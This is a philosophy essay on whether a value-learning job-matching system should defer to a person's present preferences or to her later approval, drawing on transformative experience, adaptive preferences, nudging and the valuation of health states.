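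Even if the earlier self has the authority to decide, she may not know enough to do so. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, Paul (2015) argues that this is true of some of the biggest decisions we make. Her argument depends on a distinction between two ways an experience can transform someone.

An epistemically transformative experience teaches a person what something is like when she could not have learned it any other way. The usual example is eating a durian, a pungent fruit. Someone who has never eaten anything like it cannot learn how it tastes from descriptions. A personally transformative experience changes what it is like to be her, perhaps by replacing her core preferences. Eating a durian is unlikely to do that. According to Paul, having a first child is usually transformative in both ways. A new parent learns what it is like to have a child of her own, and she may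 come to care less about her career and most about the child.

Paul's argument about the decision to have a child needs only the epistemic part:

1. People are supposed to decide by considering what having a child would be like for them.
2. Nobody can know what it would be like for her before she has one.
3. Someone who does not know what it would be like cannot rationally assign it a value, even an approximate one.
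4. Without that value she cannot compare the two options, so she cannot rationally choose between them on this basis.

The conclusion also applies to people who decide against having children because they expect to dislike it. Rules for choosing under ignorance, such as picking the option whose worst outcome is least bad, don't help, because they still need a value for each outcome even if they don't need probabilities. Paul allows that someone could choose rationally on other grounds, such as needing an heir. In *Reply to Symposiasts* (2019), she describes a hole in the decision where the value of the experience would normally go.

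If Paul is right, the woman had no grounds for giving the workshop a 6, even as a rough estimate of what working there would be worth to her. A system that left her at home because she rated home higher, at 10, would be deferring to a comparison she was in no position to make. So would a system that placed her in the workshop because she had guessed 11 for it.

### What other people can tell her

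The strongest objections are to the third premise. Dougherty and colleagues point out that knowing what an experience is like differs from knowing how good it is. They imagine a fairground closet in which visitors have an experience that almost none of them has had before. Entry is free, and thousands have gone in and all say they greatly valued it. A newcomer has no idea what happens inside, but she has excellent evidence that she would be glad to find out. Similarly, people who have never been tortured know enough about torture to refuse it.

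Testimony is usually more mixed. If half of those who try durian quite like it and half find it slightly nauseating, a newcomer can put her chances of liking it at about even and decide according to her attitude to risk. If a guidebook calls it a delicacy, a friend calls it the king of fruits and others are indifferent, she will struggle to estimate her chances. Dougherty and colleagues agree that evidence about parenthood is often like this, but they call it a familiar problem of sparse and messy evidence, which arises just as much for things we have already experienced.

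She may also know something that resembles the new experience. A person who has hated every intensely salty food has reason to expect to hate Vegemite. Sharadin (2015) argues that reasonable expectations of this kind are enough for a rational choice about having children. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* summarizes his argument that prospective parents know they will lose sleep and money, and that many of them know how that feels. The woman at home has never been in the workshop, but she knows about long hours, repetitive work and difficult people.

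Pettigrew puts the point into the mathematics of choice. If a person is unsure of her own future utilities, she can treat them as one more thing about which she has probabilities. Strohmaier and Messerli illustrate this with parents of whom 40% find that having children has a utility of 2 and 60% find that it has a utility of 4. Someone who expects to be like them can give parenthood a value of

0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.2.

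If she puts a childless life at 3, she should have a child. But the calculation assumes that the parents' numbers and hers are on a common scale, and the standard theory doesn't provide one. It also assumes that she resembles those parents. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an example from the philosopher Moss in which half of all mothers call childbirth miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who doesn't know which group she will be in can't simply apply the one-half figure to herself. A value learner has the same problem when it predicts her response from "similar" users, because its data may not include the similarity that matters.

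Surveys about parenthood show how much depends on these assumptions. Paul cites research in which parents with children at home reported lower life satisfaction on average than people without, though she notes the findings are mixed. Strohmaier and Messerli cite other work that found about a fifth of parents regret becoming parents. A prospective parent could take the first result as a warning and the second as mild encouragement, since most parents don't regret it.

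Paul replies that a person who follows such figures has stopped deciding for herself. She describes Sally, who has always believed that a child would make her happy but remains childless only because the statistics indicate that she will be better off. Paul finds this bizarre. According to the International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2020), she grants that statistics can make a choice rational but denies that they can make it authentic, because Sally would not be choosing from her own understanding of what her life would be like. Dougherty and colleagues see nothing strange in Sally's decision, because she still aims to satisfy her own preferences and has only changed her mind about what would satisfy them.

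I think Dougherty and colleagues are right about Sally, but their reply works less well for a system that acts alone. Sally weighed the figures and made the decision. If the job-matching system predicts from other women's ratings that the woman would like the workshop, and places her there without asking, she has not weighed anything. It would be better for the system to tell her the prediction.

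Villiger (2024), in *Transformative Experience*, describes a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli which found that people predict their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones. This counts against the idea that transformative experiences are uniquely hard to foresee. But people often mispredict their feelings about familiar outcomes too, so the finding gives less reason to trust their forecasts in general.

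### How much does the feeling matter?

Paul's argument also assumes that what an experience is like carries great weight in the decision. Reuter and Messerli (2018), in *Transformative Decisions*, question this with the example of a woman named Mary, who is deciding whether to have a child:

| | Weight | Score for a child | Score against |
|---|---|---|---|
| What her partner wants | 0.40 | 1 | 0 |
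| Money | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| What it would be like | 0.25 | unknown | unknown |

The two known criteria give 0.40 + 0.175 = 0.575 for having a child and 0.175 against. Even if the experience counted entirely against having a child, the total against would rise only to 0.425. Mary can therefore rank her options without knowing how the experience would count. In general, the unknown criterion can't reverse the ranking as long as its weight is smaller than the lead from the known criteria.

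When Reuter and Messerli asked people how they would weigh such criteria, what the experience would be like often played only a minor part. Strohmaier and Messerli report the criticism that people may give less weight to whatever they find hard to evaluate, even though they care about it. Paul's deeper objection is that the experience might be so wonderful or terrible that nothing else would matter. Mary's table excludes this possibility by capping every score at 1. Villiger defends Paul on this point. A cap seems reasonable for an ordinary job, where wages and hours matter a good deal and few days are ecstatic or unbearable, but it is harder to justify for parenthood or religious conversion.

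Mary's weights could also change. Once she is a mother, she might care much more about what motherhood is like. Reuter and Messerli found similar weights among people with and without children, but comparing different people would not reveal individual changes that cancel out.

Paul's own proposal is to choose based on whether one wants to discover what the new life is like, however it turns out. This at least gives a system a question the earlier self can answer. But as Villiger reports, critics ask why the unknown quality of the experience could not also outweigh the value of discovery, and the proposal offers little help in choosing between two transformative options.

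These replies fill much of the epistemic gap. They give the system a reason to inform the earlier self but little reason to overrule her, because her ignorance is no argument for any particular choice. They do not address the personal part of the transformation. Even if the woman hears and believes that nearly everyone who goes to the workshop comes to love it, she may still not want to be changed in that way. In *Effective altruism and transformative experience*, Sebo and Paul (2019) ask whether only a person's preferences before the decision should count when she foresees such a change, a question that testimony cannot answer.

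### Contentment with too little

The woman's first row may have a different defect. She may rate piecework at 10 because she has learned not to want anything else. Her 10 would then reflect a deprivation-adapted preference, which philosophers call an adaptive preference.

Jon Elster gave the classic account in *Sour Grapes* (1983). The fox in the fable can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster asked why anyone should measure a society by how well it satisfies people's wants if those wants have adjusted to what the society makes available. A government could satisfy the fox completely by keeping the grapes out of reach. Strohmaier and Messerli explain that Elster thought such a change irrational when it results from a causal process that the person doesn't intend. He distinguished it from character planning, in which a person deliberately shapes her own desires. For example,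 someone who can no longer run after an injury might teach herself to enjoy walking.

Elster's objection concerns how a preference arose. Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), instead uses a standard that does not depend on preferences. She describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala for less pay than the men and did not protest because she took the arrangement for granted. Nussbaum's list of central capabilities, the things every person should be able to do or be, includes being able to seek work on an equal basis with others. Jayamma's acceptance therefore does not show that she has what she is entitled to. But Nussbaum wants governments to secure the capability and leave people free not to use it. On her view, the woman should have a real chance of workshop employment and may then stay at home.

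Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), combines a standard of this kind with a prediction. She is concerned with preferences that people form under bad conditions, that are inconsistent with their basic flourishing, and that we would expect them to give up under better conditions. For example, a woman might eat last and least because she believes she deserves less food. Khader denies that people with such preferences lack autonomy or can't reason about their lives, since many are making the best of terrible trade-offs. She therefore wants development workers to deliberate with them about what should change.

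Khader predicts what people would prefer after exposure, but she also needs the standard of flourishing. If every preference that new conditions would reverse counted as a product of deprivation, the young Russian's socialism would count too, because wealth would end it.

A value learner can help to keep such preferences in place. Suppose that 90 of 100 women with similar histories choose piecework over workshop jobs because their families object to the jobs. A system that uses the choice formula with β set to 1 will infer that piecework is worth 2.2 units more to a typical woman in the group, since that gap makes the odds nine to one. It has recorded the families' objections as the women's taste. If it then sends workshop vacancies only to people whose predicted chance of accepting is at least one in five, no woman in the group will receive one. If the families relent a few years later and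 half of the women would accept, the system will still predict one in ten, because it makes no offers from which it could learn otherwise. A young woman who joins with a similar history will get the same prediction before she has chosen anything.

The missing offers might also have helped to change the families' minds, as the job offers in West Bengal may have done.

### In defence of making do

A value learner should not discount every preference that has adjusted to circumstances. Donald Bruckner argues in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) that many of them are rational and worth pursuing. Most people give up ambitions they can't fulfil and grow attached to the lives they have, and they would be worse off if they did not. Bruckner's test is whether the person herself endorses the preference. If the woman considers how she came to like piecework and is still glad to like it, a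 system should not dismiss her preference as sour grapes.

But deprivation can shape the woman's endorsement too. Strohmaier and Messerli raise a related problem for the proposal that people facing a change should consult their higher-order preferences, which are preferences about what to prefer. A drug addict may want the drug and also want not to want it, and most of us would side with the second wish. But higher-order preferences can change along with other preferences, and satisfying them does not always make a person's life go better. The woman's endorsement deserves more weight if she knows about other jobs and could actually take one.

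Elizabeth Barnes, in *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009), objects to how readily people call others' preferences adaptive. Many disabled people say that they value their lives as they are and would not choose to be otherwise. Critics sometimes dismiss this as adaptation to misfortune. Barnes replies that these critics assume disability is a misfortune, which is what they need to show. By the same reasoning, a majority could dismiss the contentment of any minority whose way of life it pitied. When a deaf person who has never heard declines a cochlear implant, most of the hearing people who think she is missing something have no experience of living as a deaf person.

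Barnes's argument does not justify Jayamma's wage, because we can object to unequal pay without doubting what she says about her life. But it does mean that a designer can't infer deprivation from an unusual preference or from someone having few options, and has to say what is wrong with the options.

Even a preference that came from deprivation may now be a good one to satisfy. In an example from the International Encyclopedia of Ethics, someone who suddenly becomes poor may form new preferences that are rational in her new situation, although it would have been better for her never to have become poor. Rosa Terlazzo argues in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* (2017) that the same preference can be good for its holder from one point in time and bad for her from another.

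Suppose that at eighteen the woman rated the workshop at 12 and piecework at 5. Her family kept her at home, and over the next twenty-five years she came to rate them at 6 and 10. Piecework now suits her better by the only values she has. But becoming someone whom piecework suits was bad for her at eighteen, because she then ranked piecework below the workshop. These judgements do not conflict, because each compares the two options at a single time, and neither requires a common scale for her earlier and later ratings.

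A job-matching system built on Terlazzo's argument would treat the woman and her eighteen-year-old daughter differently. It could respect the mother's preference for piecework without using that preference to decide what to offer the daughter. If it steered the daughter towards piecework until she liked it, her contentment would not excuse the steering.

### Where the earlier self's authority holds

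A person's present preferences matter to a system because they are evidence about what would be good for her and because they determine what others may do to her. The objections from ignorance and deprivation mostly weaken these preferences as evidence. Someone who has never tasted durian may be a poor judge of whether she would like it, but others still need her consent to feed it to her.

A person's earlier preferences have the most authority when she understands the new option and objects to the person it would make her. If the woman knows that members of the sect are happy, and refuses to join because she does not want to think as they do, a more accurate forecast of her happiness gives her no new reason to join. Her refusal should carry particular weight if the change would be hard to reverse. The philosopher Ullmann-Margalit suggested that a couple might live together before marrying,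 to get some sense of who they would become. Strohmaier and Messerli point out that people cannot try out having a child in this way.

She also keeps the authority to decide when she can't know what she is refusing, as with a first child. If Paul's argument succeeds, it removes the rational basis for saying yes as well as for saying no, so it gives an outsider no grounds for choosing for her.

It is a much weaker reason for never making an offer. The woman's 6 is a guess about a place she has not seen, and her 10 may partly reflect a lack of alternatives. Neither number justifies withholding workshop vacancies from her, especially if she could try the work for a week and then go home. She can still decline, and the system would learn more from her refusing a job she could really have taken than from years of her accepting piecework.

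The earlier self's authority also does not last indefinitely. Once the woman has worked in the workshop and come to prefer it, her former preference for piecework is not a reason to send her back. A change that she foresaw and asked others to resist might be an exception, but even then their case for resisting it is clearest if, like the smoker's friend, they have reason to think that something is clouding her judgement.

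## Should approval after exposure decide?

Even if the woman should be allowed to stay at the workshop once she prefers it, it doesn't follow that the system was right to place her there because she would come to approve. Her later self does seem better qualified to judge, since she has done both jobs and her earlier self had done only one. Her later self also has to live with the result, and if she stays for twenty years, the self who rated piecework at 10 may exist for only the first few weeks.

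The point about experience makes a familiar argument against paternalism support the later self. Opponents of paternalism often say that each of us knows her own life best. Sunstein (2020) finds versions of this argument in Mill's *On Liberty*, in Hayek, and in the economist Bernheim, who says that we know how we feel while others can only guess. But Sunstein points out in the same paper, *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, that someone choosing in advance has to know how she *will* feel, and may know far too little to do so. After a year at the workshop, the woman no longer has to predict what it is like.

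The point about living with the result is weaker because it assumes the placement happens. If the system leaves her at home, her earlier self lives with that result.

### Mill's competent judges

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), Mill proposed a test for deciding which of two pleasures is better. One pleasure is more desirable if all or almost all people who have experienced both prefer it, and not because they feel morally obliged to. If they disagree, the majority decides. Mill wanted to explain why a utilitarian need not envy a contented pig, which knows only its own kind of pleasure.

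The woman at home also knows only one side, so Mill's test seems to favour her later ranking. But Mill required his judges to be equally capable of enjoying both pleasures, not just acquainted with them. He needed this condition because he knew that many people love noble things when young and sink into laziness as they age. He said that these people had lost the capacity for the higher pleasures. So even for Mill, the most recent preference is not always the competent one.

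This condition is hard to apply to the woman. After a year away, she rates piecework at 4. She may now see its faults, or she may have lost the ability to enjoy a quiet morning's work at home. She is the kind of judge Mill had in mind only in the first case. The condition is also easy to abuse, since anyone who dislikes the judges' verdict can say that the judges have lost the capacity to appreciate the alternative.

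A system that relied on competent judges would also have to find them. Suppose it places 100 women in workshops. Forty leave within a month without giving a rating, and 54 of the 60 who stay say they prefer the workshop. The system records 90% approval among its judges. If everyone who left preferred piecework, the true figure is 54%, which is far below Mill's "almost all" and of little use for predicting which group any particular woman would join.

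### Can anyone be fully informed?

Later philosophers replaced Mill's panel with an idealised version of the person herself. On these full-information theories of well-being, what is good for someone depends on what she would want if she knew everything relevant. Peter Railton gave an influential version in *Moral Realism* (1986). His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, but is dehydrated and would be made worse by it. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids instead, and this is what makes clear fluids good for him.

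The informed Lonnie advises the actual Lonnie, as he is, on what to want, and can do so without being thirsty. This makes the theory attractive in the woman's case, because it seems to offer a way to decide between her earlier and later selves. Her adviser would know what it is like to do both jobs and could still recommend piecework to the woman as she is today.

David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), and Connie Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), deny that any single self could do this job. To know what each possible life would be like for her, the adviser must in some sense have lived it. If she lives them one after another and remembers them all, she cannot experience the lives that depend on ignorance of the others. Sobel's example is the life of an Amish person who does not know what life outside the community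 would be like. Someone who remembers living outside it cannot find out what that is like, even by joining the community.

The adviser could instead forget each life before starting the next, and recover all her memories at the end. But she then has to compare the lives as the person she has become. Rosati argues that a person's character affects what she can appreciate, so the adviser's final traits will make her more responsive to some lives than to others. If we imagine her with no such traits, it is unclear why the woman should care what the adviser thinks. Sobel adds that an adviser who remembered extraordinary lives might see an ordinary one as we see life after a severe brain injury, and give advice accordingly.

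These objections are most serious for choices between whole ways of life. They are less serious for a choice between two fruits, because most people can keep both tastes in mind. The woman's case lies somewhere in between. There may be a time, perhaps a few weeks after she starts, when she knows the workshop quite well and still remembers what she liked about working at home. Asking her then might be better than asking her a year later, even though she would have more experience after a year.

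### "As judged by themselves"

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein needed a more practical rule for *Nudge* (2008), their book about steering people's choices without removing any options. A cafeteria, for example, can nudge customers toward salads by listing them first on its menu. Thaler and Sunstein's rule was that nudges should make people better off by those people's own judgment.

In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2022) treats this test as hypothetical. We imagine asking the person after the nudge, when she has had time to reflect, has all the relevant evidence and is free of irrational ways of thinking. We should imagine asking whether she is glad that somebody nudged her as well as whether she is glad of her choice, because some people would rather make their own mistakes.

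Whoever applies the test must decide what counts as irrational. In one of Pettigrew's examples, a man pays £140 a month into his pension, and a nudge would lead him to pay £200. He doesn't pay the extra £60 now because he cares little about his retired self. If the person applying the test treats this as a mistake in reasoning, they correct it before asking whether he approves of the nudge, and he probably will. If they treat it as one of his values, he may not.

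Most of the examples in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) are easy. A man with heart disease wants to take his medicine but forgets, so his doctor sends him text reminders, which he welcomes. A smoker who has been trying to quit succeeds because of the pictures on cigarette packets. Both men wanted the result beforehand and approve of it afterwards. When Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any problem with self-control, 70% said yes, so cases like the smoker's may be common.

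But Sunstein also describes a woman who is enrolled by default in a cheap health plan with limited cover. She likes it and doesn't want to switch. If the default had been an expensive plan with better cover, she would have liked that one and stayed with it. Similarly, a patient who is unsure about an operation will follow his doctor's advice whether it is for or against. In each case, both nudges pass the test. Sunstein concludes that the planner then has to consider directly which outcome would be better for people's welfare, or find out what informed people actively choose. He thinks the test is still useful for ruling out outcomes that people would dislike.

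The economist Robert Sugden objected to this use of the test. Collins's *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences* quotes his reply that Sunstein is relying on the preferences people actually have after the nudge. In the health-plan case, the nudge produced those preferences.

In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) extend the problem to transformative experiences. They argue that the test gives no unique answer for some life-changing decisions, because people might be happy whichever way they chose. They say that considering people's welfare directly might settle such cases, but that there are serious questions about whether such different lives can be compared.

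The job-matching system has the same problem. The woman would be content either way, so both decisions pass the test. The farm run by the sect might pass too, unless the sect's teaching has damaged her reasoning or misled her about the facts, since the idealised question corrects only for those faults. The test rules out placing her somewhere she would hate, but it gives no basis for choosing between two lives she would come to like.

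### The contented parent

Pettigrew's main counterexample involves an outcome that the person did not want beforehand. In Happy Parent, a man prefers to stay child-free. He has friends he wants to spend time with, voluntary work he enjoys, and causes he would like to support. He has talked to enough parents to know that if he adopted a child, he would probably come to prefer being a parent. Pettigrew gives these numbers for how he would value the two lives:

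| | Child-free | Parent |
|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | 12 | 8 |
| After adopting | 4 | 128 |
| After staying child-free | 12 | 8 |

Now the government nudges him to adopt, and he does. He loves the child. He says he is glad of the nudge, and no further information or reflection would change his answer. The nudge therefore passes the test, even though the government steered him towards something he did not want, knowing that this would change what he wanted.

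The sizes of his preferences don't show that his approval is worth more than his earlier reluctance. He now favours parenthood by 124 and used to oppose it by only 4, but comparing these figures requires a common scale for the two selves. Even with one, strength of approval would be a poor guide, as an example in Harman (2009), *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, suggests. A woman with four children and a career is only just coping, and she knows that a fifth child would leave all of them considerably worse off. If she has the child, she will love it and find the thought of its not existing unbearable. If she doesn't, she will be mildly glad that she was sensible. Harman thinks she should not have the child, even though having it would make her far more intensely glad of her choice.

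Pettigrew doubts that the nudge in Happy Parent violates the man's autonomy. If autonomy meant being the only author of one's goals, nobody would have it, because everyone gets some goals from family and society. If it means endorsing one's goals on reflection, the new parent is autonomous. For someone who has not settled how much his different selves should count, and who would have chosen to stay child-free if he had, Pettigrew thinks the problem is who did the nudging. A government that may shape its citizens' goals has too much power, much as it would if it put party propaganda into schools. (Where the man has settled the question, Pettigrew's own revised test consults both selves and can sometimes permit the nudge.)

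He suggests that the same worry may apply to any actor with great power over a person's life, which could include a service that decides which job openings a woman sees. If so, her later approval would not resolve the worry, because the worry is about the service's power over what she comes to want.

### Conceiving now or waiting

The test has a first-person version, which Harman calls "I'll be glad I did it" reasoning. One evening she was deciding whether to work on a paper or go to a film. She realised that if she worked, she would be glad the next day that she had, and concluded that she should work. Her reasoning seems sensible.

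A fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby could reason in the same way. She knows that being a mother would be easier when she is older, and that having a child now would make it harder to get a good education. But she knows that she would love the child and would not wish she had waited. She concludes that she should conceive now, because she would be glad she did it. Harman assumes that this reasoning is bad, and asks how it differs from her own reasoning about the paper.

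One difference is that the girl would be glad either way. If she waits until her twenties, she will have a different child, whom Harman calls Tommy, and she will be glad she waited because otherwise Tommy would not exist. The same form of argument therefore supports both conceiving now and waiting. Harman also rejects the weaker conclusion that either choice would be reasonable. The girl's life will go so much better if she waits that conceiving now would be unreasonable, and an ordinary fourteen-year-old can see that.

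Harman thinks the young mother's preference is entirely reasonable, though another response is that love has distorted her judgement. The mother may accept that her life would have gone better if she had waited, and that she would have loved the other child just as much, but still prefer the world that contains the child she has.

Harman traces the mistake to a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, if you reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference later, and you will not then be in a worse position to judge, you should have that preference now. Some philosophers accept a similar principle about beliefs. If you know that a better-informed version of yourself will believe that it rained in Paris yesterday, you should believe it already, much as you would believe an expert. This may work for beliefs because they are always meant to be true, and the truth about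 yesterday's weather does not change. But what it is reasonable to prefer depends partly on whom you love, which changes over time. The mother has a reason to prefer her child's existence that the girl does not yet have.

Harman also applies her argument to parents who decide against a cochlear implant for their deaf baby because they expect to be glad of the choice. Her full discussion assumes that being deaf is worse than being able to hear, which Barnes would dispute. The example of the fourteen-year-old does not depend on that assumption.

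Harman's example of joining the army reserves in peacetime is closer to the woman's situation. She imagines that she is rather lazy and likes to challenge authority. The army would make her tougher and more respectful, and she would come to value those traits. She concludes that this is no reason to join, even though the change does not involve loving anybody new. Philip Pettit worried that she had refuted the principle only for preferences that come from love. Harman answers that once the general principle has failed, we have no reason to believe a restricted version. Her answer shifts the burden of proof but does not show that approving of one's new character is always as poor a guide as a mother's love for her child.

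### What is she glad about?

Harman still thinks she was right about the paper. Her life would go better if she worked that evening, which explains both why she would be glad and why she should work. Being glad is usually a sign of such a fact, so it normally gives us some reason to think a choice is right, though further facts can cancel that reason.

She lists several facts that do. Our gladness might be unreasonable, as it would be if a drug made us pleased with terrible decisions. It might also rest on misleading evidence, or come from love for a particular person or from being unable to identify with the person we would otherwise have become.

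A system using the woman's approval as evidence would therefore have to find out what she is glad about. If she says that the pay is better than she expected and the supervisor is fair, her approval is good evidence that the placement suited her, because her earlier self would have cared about both if she had known. If she says that she couldn't bear to leave her friends at the next bench, or that she can't imagine being someone who stayed at home all day, her approval depends on changes that the placement caused. That is still a good reason not to send her home, but it is weak evidence about where she should have gone in the first place, because she would probably have become attached to other things if she had stayed at home.

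Asking people in the other situation may also help. If women at home would also be glad to be there, approval does not favour either choice. If they would wish they had gone to the workshop, the case for placing them there looks better. Harman considers a similar principle, that you should do something if you would be glad to have done it and would regret not doing it. None of her examples refutes it, but she leaves it open because there may be reasonable aversions that mirror reasonable attachments. A value learner would find it hard to apply for a more practical reason, since women who have never seen the workshop can hardly regret missing it.

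The same caution applies to ratings from other people. *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* (Harman, 2015) argues that a woman can rely on what parents say to decide rationally about motherhood. But it also discusses the objection that such testimony is unreliable because parents think about how glad they are that their children exist. A system that averaged parents' ratings would repeat any such mistake each time it recommended parenthood to a user.

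### Patients and the public

Health agencies have had to choose between these two kinds of judge. To decide which medicines to pay for, they need to compare treatments that relieve symptoms with treatments that prolong life, and many use quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, to do it. A year in full health counts as 1, being dead counts as 0, and most years of illness fall in between. The time trade-off is one way to find the value for a given condition. If someone is indifferent between ten years with the condition and eight years in full health, a year with the condition is worth 0.8 to her.

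How highly people value life with a health condition depends on whom researchers ask. In *Whose Quality of Life?* (2003), Peter Ubel, George Loewenstein and Christopher Jepson cite studies in which the public valued life on dialysis at 0.39 and dialysis patients valued it at 0.56. For life with a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which waste leaves the body, the figures were 0.80 and 0.92. These gaps are large compared with the average in a 2010 meta-analysis by Yvette Peeters and Anne Stiggelbout, which found that patients' time trade-off values averaged only about 0.05 higher than the public's.

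Patients may have discovered that the condition is less bad than they feared, or they may have changed what they care about, and some may also use the rating scale differently. In *Misremembering Colostomies?* (2006), Dylan Smith and colleagues found that people whose colostomies had been reversed valued life with a colostomy less than current patients did. Both groups had lived with and without a colostomy, so experiencing both states was not enough to make them agree.

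Using the values of patients who have adapted, instead of the public's, makes a cure look less valuable and longer survival with the illness more valuable. Based on the dialysis figures and without discounting, giving a patient ten years of full health instead of ten years on dialysis would add 6.1 QALYs by the public's values and 4.4 by the patients'. Giving a dying patient ten more years on dialysis would add 3.9 by the public's values and 5.6 by the patients'.

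In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) uses the public's values. Patients describe their health on the EQ-5D-5L, a questionnaire that covers five areas, such as pain and anxiety, with five levels for each. A model called a value set then turns their answers into a number. NICE's *Better data for better decisions* explains that researchers build the value set by asking members of the public to judge health states, so that it reflects what society considers important. According to ABPI's *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, NICE confirmed on 27 August 2026 that it would adopt a new value set based on more recent research.

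The public's judgement changes too. NICE thought the old value set was out of date partly because the population, healthcare and awareness of health problems had changed since the 1990s, and what people considered important had probably changed with them. As OHE's *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set* explains, the people who supply the values consider their own health from a personal perspective. They do not decide how to share out a health budget. When they value a condition they have never had, they are in much the same position as the woman rating a workshop she has not seen.

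Sweden's medicines-pricing agency, TLV, requires health to be valued by asking people who have the condition how they experience their quality of life. The requirement is in its *Allmänna riktlinjer för subvention och prissättning av läkemedel* (2026), which it has applied since 1 October 2026. Patients can value their own health directly, for instance with a time trade-off, or fill in a questionnaire such as the EQ-5D. Quantify Research's *TLV update* (2026) describes the new guidelines as mainly a consolidation of existing practice. *Experience-Based Swedish TTO and VAS Value Sets for EQ-5D-5L Health States* (Burström, Teni and colleagues, 2020) provides suitable value sets, based on valuations by people living in the health states concerned.

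TLV does not explain in its guidelines why patients should be the judges, though Mill's argument is an obvious possible reason. The guidelines also leave some room for the public's values, because a company that uses a questionnaire must name the scoring system, but TLV does not specify whose values that system should contain. TLV also accepts higher costs for more severe conditions. It grades severity separately, taking into account symptoms and limits on what patients can do, so a condition need not count as mild because the patient is content.

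### Where illness differs from a new job

Patients and the public mostly agree on the ranking but disagree about how bad the condition is. A patient who values life with a colostomy at 0.92 still ranks it below full health and would presumably accept a safe cure. The woman's two selves, by contrast, disagree about which job is better, so adjusting the size of their valuations would not reconcile them.

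Illness also usually takes options away. A patient's high rating may partly reflect making the best of a loss, so it can resemble a preference adapted to deprivation. The workshop adds an option, and if the woman can still go home, her decision to stay is better evidence than a patient's acceptance of an inescapable illness. Her staying no longer provides that evidence if the piecework has since gone to someone else.

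The agencies also use patients' preferences without causing the illnesses that may have changed them. A job-matching system, however, decides who goes to the workshop and may then count their later approval as proof that it succeeded.

NICE and TLV also have to divide limited money among patients. The public pays for the treatments and anyone may need them, which is a reason to consult people who do not have the condition. The woman's choice between two jobs does not draw on a shared budget in the same way, so this is not a reason to let strangers decide which job is better for her.

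## Can both selves be given weight?

The simplest compromise is to require both selves to approve. The job-matching system would place the woman in the workshop only if she approved beforehand and would be glad of it afterwards. Pettigrew considers this as a repair to the "as judged by themselves" test, which Thaler and Sunstein apply only after the nudge. Requiring both approvals blocks the nudge in Happy Parent, because the man does not want a child when the government starts nudging him.

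For the woman, though, the double test in effect gives her earlier self a veto. She ranks piecework first today, so a placement fails the test. Leaving her at home passes, because she keeps her present preferences and so approves both now and later. A system that followed only her present preferences would make the same choice.

The test can also reject every option. In *Prudence for changing selves*, Bykvist (2006) discusses someone who knows that if she marries she will prefer being single, and that if she stays single she will prefer being married. She would regret either choice, so neither passes the test, but she has to make one.

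### Two approvals and a worse life

Pettigrew's main objection is that the double test can approve something bad. He calls his counterexample Unhappy Parent:

| | Child-free | Parent |
|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | 120 | 128 |
| After adopting | 8 | 12 |
| After staying child-free | 120 | 128 |

The man slightly prefers parenthood now. If he adopts, he will still prefer it, by 12 to 8, and if he doesn't, he will wish he had. A nudge towards adoption therefore passes the test at both times. But becoming a parent would sharply lower the value he puts on either life. He would rate his life at 12 as a parent, but at 120 if he stayed child-free. Pettigrew thinks it would be better for him to stay child-free and live with the slight regret.

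The double test misses this loss because it checks only which number is larger within each row, and the loss appears only when we compare rows. That comparison requires the numbers in both rows to be on the same scale. If the man had merely started scoring more harshly after adopting, so that his 12 meant what his 128 used to mean, there would be nothing wrong with the nudge.

### Asking the self who leads the life

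*Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (Bykvist 2007) presents a case with the same structure. Bykvist uses positive numbers for lives a person likes, negative numbers for lives she dislikes, and zero for lives to which she is indifferent.

| | First life | Second life |
|---|---|---|
| If she leads the first life | 0 | −2 |
| If she leads the second life | 8 | 6 |

Suppose someone prefers the first of two lives whichever one she leads, so the first seems better for her. Yet she would be indifferent to the first life while leading it, and would like the second while leading it. On the principle that a life is good for someone if and only if she likes it while living it, the second is good for her and the first is not. This principle and the one that favors the life she prefers either way both sound reasonable, but they contradict each other here.

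Bykvist gives up the principle about preferring one life whichever she leads. On his view, we should compare how she would feel about each life while leading it, which is 0 for the first and 6 for the second (the diagonal entries in the table). How she would feel about a life while not leading it makes no difference to how good it would be for her. McKerlie (2007), in *Comments on Krister Bykvist 'Prudence for Changing Selves'*, broadly agreed with this solution.

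The diagonal can account for regret. Bykvist considers someone who is content with his career but deeply regrets never having written a book that expressed his best ideas. His regret matters, but if we ask how he feels about his life as a whole, his answer already takes it into account. The child-free man's 120 would likewise include any regret he has.

On the diagonal, the woman's 10 for piecework while she does it is compared with her 12 for the workshop once she works there, so the workshop ranks higher. Her present 6 for the workshop doesn't affect the result. However, Bykvist assumes for simplicity that a person's attitudes stay the same throughout each possible life, so the model includes nobody like the woman before her placement, who already exists and has a view about what should happen to her.

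Bykvist (2022), in *Wellbeing and Changing Attitudes Across Time*, discusses attitudes that change within a single life. According to Moreno (2025), in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, Bykvist again defends the diagonal, on which how good a period is for someone depends only on how she feels about it at the time. Moreno objects that this ignores what people care about outside the present, since a young person may care what happens to her when she is old.

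Moreno suggests that the diagonal seems right because many of our attitudes to other times are only hypothetical. For example, someone who loves grapes but knows she will dislike them when she is old might say that she values having grapes. She means that she would enjoy some now. She does not care whether her older self gets any, so her present and future preferences do not conflict.

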